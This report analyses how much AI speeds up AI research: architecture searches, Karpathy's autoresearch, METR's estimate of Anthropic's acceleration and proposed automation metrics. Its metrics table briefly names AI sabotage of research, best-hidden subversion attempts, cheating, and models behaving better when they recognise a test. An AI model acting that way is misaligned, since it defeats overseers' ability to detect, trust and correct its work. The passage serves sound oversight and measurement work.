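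On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on benchmarks the search had used and by 0.29 points on new ones. Some of the gain seems to carry over to new tests and larger networks, but part of it probably comes from selecting designs that suited the original benchmarks.

The finalists also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed considerably more memory. Each network in the final test trained on 15 billion tokens (pieces of text). DeltaNet could train on about 18 billion in the time the fastest finalist takes to train on 15 billion, and the extra training might close some or all of the gap. A laboratory choosing between them would need a comparison at equal cost.

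The first version of the paper likened the work to AlphaGo's success and called the system artificial superintelligence for AI research. Some readers accepted the engineering but dismissed the tone as hype, and the current version is more restrained. It still emphasises that the number of discoveries grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. The average results of the top 50 designs also kept rising, which is better evidence of progress. Any process that passes a fixed bar at a steady rate will add discoveries in proportion to experiments, even if its best result stops improving.

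The most useful finding for measuring AI's share may be the breakdown of where the system's ideas came from. A language model classified each design component by source, attributing 52% to the human literature, 38% to the system's analysis of its own experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, only 7% of components were attributed to original ideas. These figures depend on the classifier's judgment, but they suggest the system mostly selected and combined known ideas.

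### Attributing the gains in Jet-Nemotron

In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used a more traditional search, in which no language model proposed designs. They took a trained language model, froze part of it, and replaced most of its full attention with linear attention. They measured accuracy after each step, which shows how much the automated steps contributed.

| Step | What made the choice | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths |
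|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which layers keep full attention | Automated search | +3.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Pick the best existing linear-attention block | Comparison of known designs | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Replace it with a new block | Researchers' own design | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Set the block's dimensions | Automated search | +1.8 | +2.1 |

The two automated steps account for 4.8 of the 5.3 points gained on general knowledge and 6.8 of the 8.4 gained in maths. However, people decided what those steps would search. The last step also made the model larger without making it noticeably slower, and the larger size probably explains part of that step's gain.

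The resulting 2-billion-weight model beat the similarly sized Qwen3-1.7B on a harder general-knowledge test and generated text 47 times as fast on long inputs. Gu and colleagues searched at nearly the final size, so they didn't have to assume that gains in a tiny test network would carry over to a larger one. But they concede that an architecture found by modifying a trained model may not be the best one for training from scratch, the case that matters most for a new frontier model.

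### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a much simpler system called autoresearch. He gave a coding agent a program that trains a small language model, along with instructions for what to explore. The agent changes the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on validation data. It keeps the change if the error falls and otherwise undoes it. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

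The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reported. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Testing the changes on a second model was important because if each of 700 useless changes had a 1% chance of looking good by luck, the agent would keep about seven of them. But the larger model was still tiny by frontier standards.

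Many of the improvements were adjustments to training settings rather than new architecture. Garry's List gives the changes from a run in which the agent kept 15 of 83. They include smaller batches of training text, different learning rates and a longer slowdown at the end of training. A few changed the structure, such as by limiting how much earlier text some attention layers could use.

For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to take inspiration from the public NanoGPT speedrun. The agent tried more architectural changes, some of which helped, and training time fell to 1.65 hours. It chose and implemented these changes, but the contest's participants had contributed many of the ideas. Karpathy had also used the speedrun himself. In a January post quoted by Willison (2026), he reported a training time of 3.04 hours and said that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun.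 Training time fell by a third between that post and the first autoresearch run, and by 18% over the agent's two rounds. Early gains are usually easier to find, so this doesn't show that the agent was a worse researcher.

METR (2026) considers public contests such as the speedrun useful evidence because they let researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. In one such comparison, on a task that represents months of human work, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3% of the human progress, according to the brief listing in Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*.

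By contrast, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) covers a larger set of 10,469 agent experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, and concludes that the agents were doing research rather than tuning hyperparameters. Both results could be right, because a new video task may leave plenty of room to choose between kinds of network, whereas people have already optimised the speedrun's architecture for years.

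*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that its agent beat human experts on a single-GPU version of Karpathy's task. It also offers a proof that the search converges to the best achievable result. That guarantee is weak, because random search over a finite set will also find the best option eventually. A laboratory needs to know how long the search takes and whether the set contains anything better than what people already use.

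### AI takes over the search space

In some of the newest systems, a language model designs the search space, which used to be the main human contribution. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the model writes a first architecture and turns it into a set of options for a conventional search program. The combination beat published results on 11 of 17 small and medium-sized tasks. The language model found a strong design quickly but then made little further progress, and switching to the conventional search at that point worked better than asking the model for more proposals. The advantage of switching is uncertain, because it was statistically significant on only three of the six tasks that the researchers repeated.

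*Large Discovery Models* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to autoresearch. The language model chooses which quantities to adjust, such as the network's width and depth, and a statistical model guides the search through them. If progress stalls, the language model changes the search space. In both systems, people still choose the task, the measure of success and the budget.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* that those remaining decisions can have a large effect. Over ten weeks, one agent ran about 100 experiments on an unusual image network. It chose every experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results, and the researchers recorded each time they stepped in.

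The agent soon got stuck adjusting settings, and only 6 of 29 attempts in that period helped. It didn't change its approach until the researchers gave it access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. The share of its ideas that changed code then rose from 5% to 76%, though the underlying model was the same. Counting only who proposed each experiment would miss this human contribution.

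The experiment also shows that a weak starting point can inflate AI's apparent contribution. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.9 points, but 21.4 of those came from the agent's first idea, which was to add a feedforward layer. That layer is a standard part of a Transformer, so most of the gain came from filling an obvious gap.

On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, only 2 of 18 ideas helped. Together, those two added 0.26 points, and the improved network had 20% more weights. The better one adapted a published technique called Linformer, and the researchers had included that general approach in a list of suggestions. Linformer's inventors, the researchers and the agent could all deserve part of the credit.

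Some earlier findings also reversed at larger scale. Removing one form of random noise from training improved accuracy by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by 0.60 points with a larger network and a harder dataset. The agent carried over its old settings and retuned them only after the researchers told it to. At a frontier laboratory, this kind of mistake could waste a very expensive training run.

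### AI-found components in frontier models

The public evidence is clearest for open models, whose developers publish the architecture. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model from 2024, uses the squared ReLU that Primer's search found. Nvidia has also applied search to small language models. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that an architecture found by search beat every comparable model with about 500 million weights by at least 1.2 points on commonsense reasoning. None of these models was among the most capable of its time.

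Closed laboratories reveal much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the architecture, citing competition and safety, so outsiders couldn't tell whether AI had found any of its components. More recently, an OpenAI researcher said Codex had suggested important ideas for pre-training, but didn't say whether any of them concerned the architecture. AlphaEvolve's faster kernels helped to train Gemini, but they sped up the network's calculations on the chip without changing its architecture.

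The answer also depends on what counts as "found by AI". Laboratories commonly use automated tests to choose settings such as a network's width or learning rate. If random search counts as AI, AI-found components are probably common in frontier models. If only new mechanisms proposed by a language model count, there is too little public evidence to say whether any frontier model contains one.

### Counting the credit

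A laboratory could measure AI's contribution by the number of changes AI proposed, the number of those the laboratory kept, or the computing power they saved. Suppose agents propose 90 changes to an architecture and people propose 10. The laboratory keeps 15 of the agents' changes, each of which cuts the computing power needed for training by 1%. It also keeps 5 of the people's changes, four of which save 2% each and one of which saves 30%.

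| What the laboratory counts | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Changes kept | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Compute saved by kept changes | 14% | 35% | 26% |

If training originally took 1,000 hours, AI's changes alone would reduce it to 860, people's changes alone to 646, and both together to 555. Subtracting hours would give more credit to whichever group's changes came first, because later savings apply to a shorter run. Using logarithms avoids this problem, and AI's share is ln(0.860) / ln(0.555), or 26%.

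Compute saved is a better measure of how much AI speeds up progress than the number of proposals or the number of kept changes. The number of proposals mainly reflects how easy they are to generate. The number of kept changes can be misleading because a change that once helped may become useless or harmful after later ones. When Prime Intellect had agents compete in the speedrun, it tested the effect of removing components one at a time. In one thorough round, removing harmful components and retuning some settings shortened the record run by about 20 training steps. This kind of pruning took only about 5% of all runs.

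A laboratory should also record where each idea came from. If the agents copied 10 of their 15 successful changes from a public project written by people, AI originated only about 9% of the savings, although it still found and adapted the copied changes. The same rule should apply to staff, who also take ideas from papers.

Measuring each saving at full scale would be too expensive, but a laboratory could retrain models of two or three smaller sizes without the change and see whether its benefit holds as model size increases. The laboratory could then publish the total savings from AI's ideas and from people's ideas without describing any of them.

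## Whether progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

If AI makes a laboratory faster, the laboratory's models should start to improve faster. To check this, researchers have to compare the pace of progress before and after some date, using one scale for models that are years apart in ability, and then work out how much of any change AI caused. METR tried this at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that progress had become about twice as fast and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can check part of the first conclusion, but the second is based largely on METR's judgment.

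### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can track several years of progress, which no single benchmark can, because it links easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that have taken both. It relates a model's score on a benchmark, p, to three numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should get 50% on it, a model at 155 should get 73%, and one at 170 should get 98%. Models above that level should all score close to 100%, so comparing them requires harder benchmarks.

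The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The scores of most recent frontier models have a margin of error of 2 or 3 points.

Benchmarks are better at ranking models than at comparing the gaps between them, because the size of each gap depends on the scoring formula's assumptions about task difficulty. If the hardest tasks differ more in difficulty than assumed, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest. This kind of error doesn't change the ranking, but it may distort an estimate of acceleration, which relies on comparing gaps.

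Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes some of the company's internal benchmarks. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Finding a change of slope

The usual method is to fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, called the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration, which can depend heavily on the breakpoint. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview tried two breakpoints. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The second estimate depended on a line fitted to very few models over about two months, so one unusually strong model could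 make that line very steep.

In Epoch AI's public scores, the measured acceleration also depends on the endpoint. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic's best public models gained about 13 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), they gained 22 a year, 1.7 times as fast. But Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower. Ending the comparison at Opus 5 gives 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. With Fable 5 as the endpoint, the margin of error on its score alone gives a range of 1.4 to 2.1 times.

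These two-point slopes are crude. For a better estimate, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and one that rises ever more steeply, and tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting. This guards against choosing a complicated curve only because it fits the old data. By April, three of the study's four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem at length before answering.

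A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 15 points a year, and a new and larger family of models adds 6 points once. In the year of the jump, the models gain 21 points, an apparent acceleration by a factor of 1.4. If nothing else changes, the average gain over two years falls to 18 points a year, and the factor falls to 1.2. A real doubling of the rate would still be a doubling after two years, so the best way to tell a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration is to wait for more models.

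Outsiders have to wait longest, because laboratories don't release every model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could include models Anthropic had not released, and dated them by the day most of the company's employees got access. These extra models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR interviewed Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for internal models, as well as data on training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. It didn't ask to try the unreleased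 models. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, but METR got most of what it requested.

The report came out on November 5. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
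| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval, whose lower end is still a large acceleration, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, it leaves out the choice of which models to include, and METR got a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the spacing problem again, and more precise scores for the same models wouldn't solve it.

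The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny describes two readings that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and would favour 1.4. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case adding the competitors could distort the comparison, and this would favour 1.9. The public evidence doesn't settle which reading is right.

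METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, and METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Even with that evidence, the people who worked on the project didn't fully agree. Most thought a doubling was likely, but only for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

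METR said it could be overstating the acceleration because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. It said it could also be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

### The pace elsewhere

The industry as a whole shows no change as sudden as this. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year. So the industry sped up two years ago and has kept roughly the same pace since.

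This is compatible with a recent acceleration at Anthropic. The industry's best score comes from whichever company is ahead, and for most of this period that was OpenAI. Anthropic could speed up for months while catching up without changing that score. If it stays ahead and keeps its new pace, Epoch AI's line should begin to steepen.

OpenAI's own figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 1.2 times Epoch AI's 14 points a year, though two versions of an index can differ by that much for other reasons.

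OpenAI has published another measure that does show a sharp change. It uses the logarithm of perplexity to track how well OpenAI's models predict text and code they haven't seen, with lower scores being better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade. Pre-training determines this score, so the score leaves out most of what post-training adds.

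The score hardly moved for nearly three years. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, and rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. ECI rose steadily during the same years because of reasoning and other post-training. A lab's progress can therefore speed up on one measure and not on another.

OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. A steeper curve doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. The curve is also uncertain, because the set of unseen text is small and OpenAI may not have fully corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

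Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, takes a much more alarming view. He thinks METR's findings match what the labs have reported all along, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also argues that a single jump at Mythos could explain Anthropic's record if only its public models are considered, but that its internal models rule this out.

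The internal models do make the single step less plausible, but a doubling isn't enough for his extrapolation, which also requires the pace to keep rising. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the result. Readers can't check the bottleneck analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

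### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had to rely largely on ruling out other explanations, because there is no version of Anthropic that works without AI to compare against.

The most obvious alternative explanation is training compute, but growth in compute can't explain a steeper line unless that growth has sped up. If Anthropic had quadrupled its training compute every year since 2023, compute would have added about the same number of points each year before and after October 2025. METR saw the company's figures for training compute and is confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause. This is its firmest finding on causes, though the figures are not public.

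The interviews gave some direct support for AI as the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two of coding, and that they now test many more ideas with AI's help. AI could plausibly speed up research this way even though people still choose the ideas. METR also considers the interviews and staff surveys consistent with a doubling, but employees' estimates of their own uplift are too imprecise to confirm one.

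In other interviews, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. METR itself calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

The 80% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of the speedup rather than of the total pace. Suppose Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace. If its researchers lost their AI tools, 80% of the increase would disappear, and the company would work at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies its speed by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

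| Total acceleration | Pace without AI, if 80% is due to AI | AI's effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused only half of the increase, AI would multiply the company's speed by about 1.3. All these figures rest on the assumption that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. Staff were already using coding agents in 2025, so losing every AI tool might slow the company to below its old pace, and AI's full effect could be somewhat larger than these figures.

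METR's account of the timing is also hard to reconcile with the main analysis, which fits one steady slope from October 2025 onwards, 1.9 times the old one. If AI caused 30% of the extra speed at first and 80% a year later, other causes would have contributed 0.63 of the old pace in late 2025 but only 0.18 in October 2026. To keep the slope steady, their contribution would have had to shrink exactly as fast as AI's grew. That could happen if a new training method gave a large early benefit that later ran out. Otherwise, the true path probably wasn't a single straight line.

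dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a path of that kind. The writer had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits the scores well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. On dprkay's guess, Anthropic was going about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. The margins of error are wide enough to allow that, and also to allow an unbroken curve with no clear break in it.

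### Why Anthropic's own estimates changed

Anthropic published several of its own estimates in the months before METR's report. Some describe the slope of its capabilities index and others describe AI's effect on the speed of research, so they don't form a single series.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Slope 1.9 or 4.3 times the old one, due to human research |
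| April | Opus 4.7 system card | New model 1 point above the old trend, Mythos Preview 5.8 above |
| August | Public version of a report | AI speeds up research significantly, but by less than 2 times |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling due to AI |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card | Slope 1.7 times the old one |

In April, after interviewing those involved, the company was confident that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. It also estimated that the model's help had less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Doubling the pace would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. Opus 4.7 was then close to the old trend, which made Mythos Preview look like a one-off.

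METR had already objected, in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, that this argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

In August, Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than 2 times. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

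The September finding and METR's November estimate measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the speed of progress, while METR's figure of 1.9 is the acceleration from all causes. METR guesses that AI alone has sped Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, which is less than a doubling. Whether that crosses a formal threshold depends on how the threshold defines the doubling.

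The rest of the change comes from new data, because earlier documents could make little or no use of the newest unreleased models. Those models account for the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, as Infobae reported. That 0.2 difference is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Compute for experiments is the most serious rival explanation, because METR's firm conclusion covers only the compute used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration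 to below 50%.

If AI doubled Anthropic's research labour and the company also doubled its experiment compute relative to its old trend, software progress would be twice as fast. If compute had stayed on trend, the doubled labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, providing 46% of the gain.

The same numbers give AI a larger share of the gain if that share is measured by how much would be lost without AI. Removing AI but keeping the extra chips would slow progress from 2 times the old pace to 1.37 times, which would eliminate 63% of the gain. The two shares differ because labour and compute each make the other more useful, so part of the gain requires both. One could even credit AI with the whole doubling, because Anthropic wouldn't have bought the chips without it. Tadepalli's argument relies on the company's incentives rather than its accounts, so it is stronger evidence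 that the 80% could be much too high than it is for any particular replacement.

Anthropic's speedup may also just come from large-scale training for reasoning, which it adopted a year after OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't double until late 2025, a change visible in public scores. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were too weak at the time, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

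This is a good argument because it shows that a laboratory's slope can double without help from automated researchers. The dates fit less well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The delay would have to be in scaling the method up rather than in adopting it. The idea also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered most in late 2025. If Anthropic has caught up on a method, its line should stay straight at the new slope in 2027, as OpenAI's did, whereas it should keep getting steeper as the models improve if AI is driving the acceleration.

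An unusually slow baseline would inflate the ratio, and Epoch AI's scores give some evidence that the baseline was slow. In the seven months before October 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's best public models gained only about 9 points a year, while the industry gained 14. The current AECI slope is around 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 puts the old slope at about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20, the ratio would be about 1.5. A slow baseline could therefore explain a good part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

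More staff would also speed up progress. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. As with training compute, steady growth wouldn't steepen the trend. By the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling software progress through hiring alone would take about 3.5 times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied. A company would struggle to find that many good researchers in a year, but hiring could easily explain a tenth or a fifth of the acceleration.

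Better training data could raise scores without anyone working faster, which makes it harder to separate AI's contribution from other causes. On dprkay's redrawn chart, the smaller Opus models have recently gained almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. One possible reason is that Anthropic trains the smaller models partly on the larger ones' output. Their progress would then depend on AI, but they would gain faster only until they got close to the larger models. An estimate based on how much faster researchers work would leave out this contribution from AI.

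Anthropic may also have trained its models more heavily on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. METR had access to some internal benchmarks, which Anthropic's staff can train on but competitors can't. The overlap between training tasks and benchmarks needn't be deliberate, because laboratories and benchmark designers both favour tasks that a computer can mark. Benchmark designers also add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. dprkay suspects that this interaction between training and benchmark design makes an index more likely to follow a straight line, whatever the true path of ability.

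### Faster on benchmarks and faster at work

Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work also applies when an index rises faster. Forecasters convert scores such as ECI into the length of task that an AI can complete, then project that length out to systems that do years of work alone. Naam finds that real work at OpenAI and Google falls increasingly short of those projections.

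Naam's objection doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which METR limited to well-specified tasks. It does make that estimate weaker evidence that AI development will soon run itself. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the laboratory with the clearest acceleration, because the company hasn't published the kind of detail that OpenAI has.

OpenAI's figures come closer to linking the two. The company separates the inputs to its research, such as staff, compute and agents, from the research process and its output (better models). The inputs and the process have changed a lot in 2026. Use of agents has risen sharply, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported. Some work that used to take researchers several days now takes one. Yet OpenAI's capabilities index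 is rising only slightly faster than the industry's long-run trend.

One possible explanation is that many of the extra experiments weren't worth running before. Another, which OpenAI itself raises, is that compute already limits how quickly the company can learn from them. The benefit also may not have reached the scores yet, since an idea tested in August may not go into a finished model until months later. If this delay is the main reason, OpenAI's index should steepen during the first half of 2027. If it doesn't, the extra activity has produced much less progress than its volume suggests.

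## Warning thresholds and what laboratories disclose

By the time a capabilities index starts rising faster, the research behind the newest models is months old. A laboratory that wants earlier warning has to measure its own work as well as its models' scores, and outsiders benefit only if the laboratory discloses the results.

### What a laboratory could track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics in four groups. They include measures of how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people can still oversee the work.

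| Group | Metric | What could make it mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tests | Models may have trained on the tasks, and real work is messier |
| Experimental | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| Experimental | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | An AI that nobody instructed may behave differently |
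| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Better data or larger training runs can also cause it |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | People judge their own gains badly |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may play it down to protect their reputations |
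| Operational | How researchers spend their time | The company's priorities may have changed |
| Operational | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Checks that catch human errors may miss AI's |
| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert research | The best-hidden attempts go uncounted |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
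| Organisational | Division of compute between activities | Customer demand changes it too |
| Organisational | Capital share of research spending | A larger training run raises it |
| Organisational | What AI may do without approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

The capital share is the fraction of all research and development spending, including salaries, that goes to compute. As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Laboratories already keep these accounts for budgets and taxes, so they can easily produce the figure.

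The capital share is a crude measure of automation, though, because AI labour is so cheap. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, for a capital share of 67%. If agents replace $100 million of the non-compute spending and use an extra $20 million of compute, the share rises only to 69%. If the laboratory automates nothing but spends another $1 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 75%. The share can even fall during automation. If agents make good researchers more valuable, and competition for those researchers raises non-compute spending to $1.3 billion, the share drops to 61%.

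Breaking compute down by use would help, because automation directly raises only the compute spending on agents. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing a laboratory's internal use of its models with its customers' use, so that ordinary growth isn't mistaken for automation.

One proposal is to track researchers' time with software that classifies what is on each person's screen. Some categories would cover research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and others would cover dealing with AI, such as giving it instructions, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes. The laboratory would report the mean and median share of time in each category. A shift from research to dealing with AI would be strong evidence of automation, and it wouldn't depend on researchers' guesses about their own productivity.

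But the software would miss a researcher who works out an idea on a walk, and people may spend more of their time thinking once agents write the code. A drop in review time is also hard to interpret. If researchers cut their weekly review from 12 hours to 6 while the agents' output doubles, each piece of work gets a quarter of the review time it used to. The agents may have become reliable enough to need less checking, or the staff may have stopped checking properly. The laboratory would also need the defect rate to know which.

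### Signs of faster automation and their innocent explanations

Five changes would suggest that automation is speeding up. Each of them can also happen for other reasons.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks move from AL3 to AL4 or AL5 | Many tasks were just below the line, or staff came to trust the same model more | The share at every level, on a fixed task list |
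| Fewer human hours per point on a capabilities index | More chips, or tools that staff built for an earlier model | Compute per point, and a rule for dividing shared work |
| Rising capital share | Larger training runs, dearer chips or waste | Spending on agents alone |
| Shorter gaps between generations | Smaller improvements, or several teams working in parallel | Points gained per generation |
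| A steeper index without faster growth in compute | A slow earlier period, a new training method, or an index that favours easily checked tasks | A longer baseline and tests of judgment |

A single large purchase of chips could produce three of these signs at once by raising the capital share, letting training runs finish sooner and reducing the human hours behind each point. The three together are therefore less convincing than they seem. A steeper index with steady growth in compute is better evidence, provided that the laboratory counts compute for experiments as well as for training. A rise in automation levels is also better evidence, because extra chips alone don't let an agent lead a task it couldn't lead before.

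Automation can also speed up without all of these signs appearing. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November 2026 to January to improve the model's safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A longer gap before that model won't mean research has slowed. Chan and colleagues warn of a more serious problem, which is that automating one human task that is holding up everything else could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics, since it is only one task among many.

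### Where the laboratories draw the line

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling more capable models. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. The doubling counts even if Anthropic only expects it, but automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

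The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest progress it has sustained without significant help from AI. If that pace was faster than METR's baseline, the ratio is lower than METR's 1.9. Anthropic also compares its pace with what it would expect now without much help from AI, and by METR's figures, that ratio is only about 1.6 or 1.7. The version of the policy that Chan and colleagues quoted in March 2026 used another baseline, the progress of 2018 to 2024.

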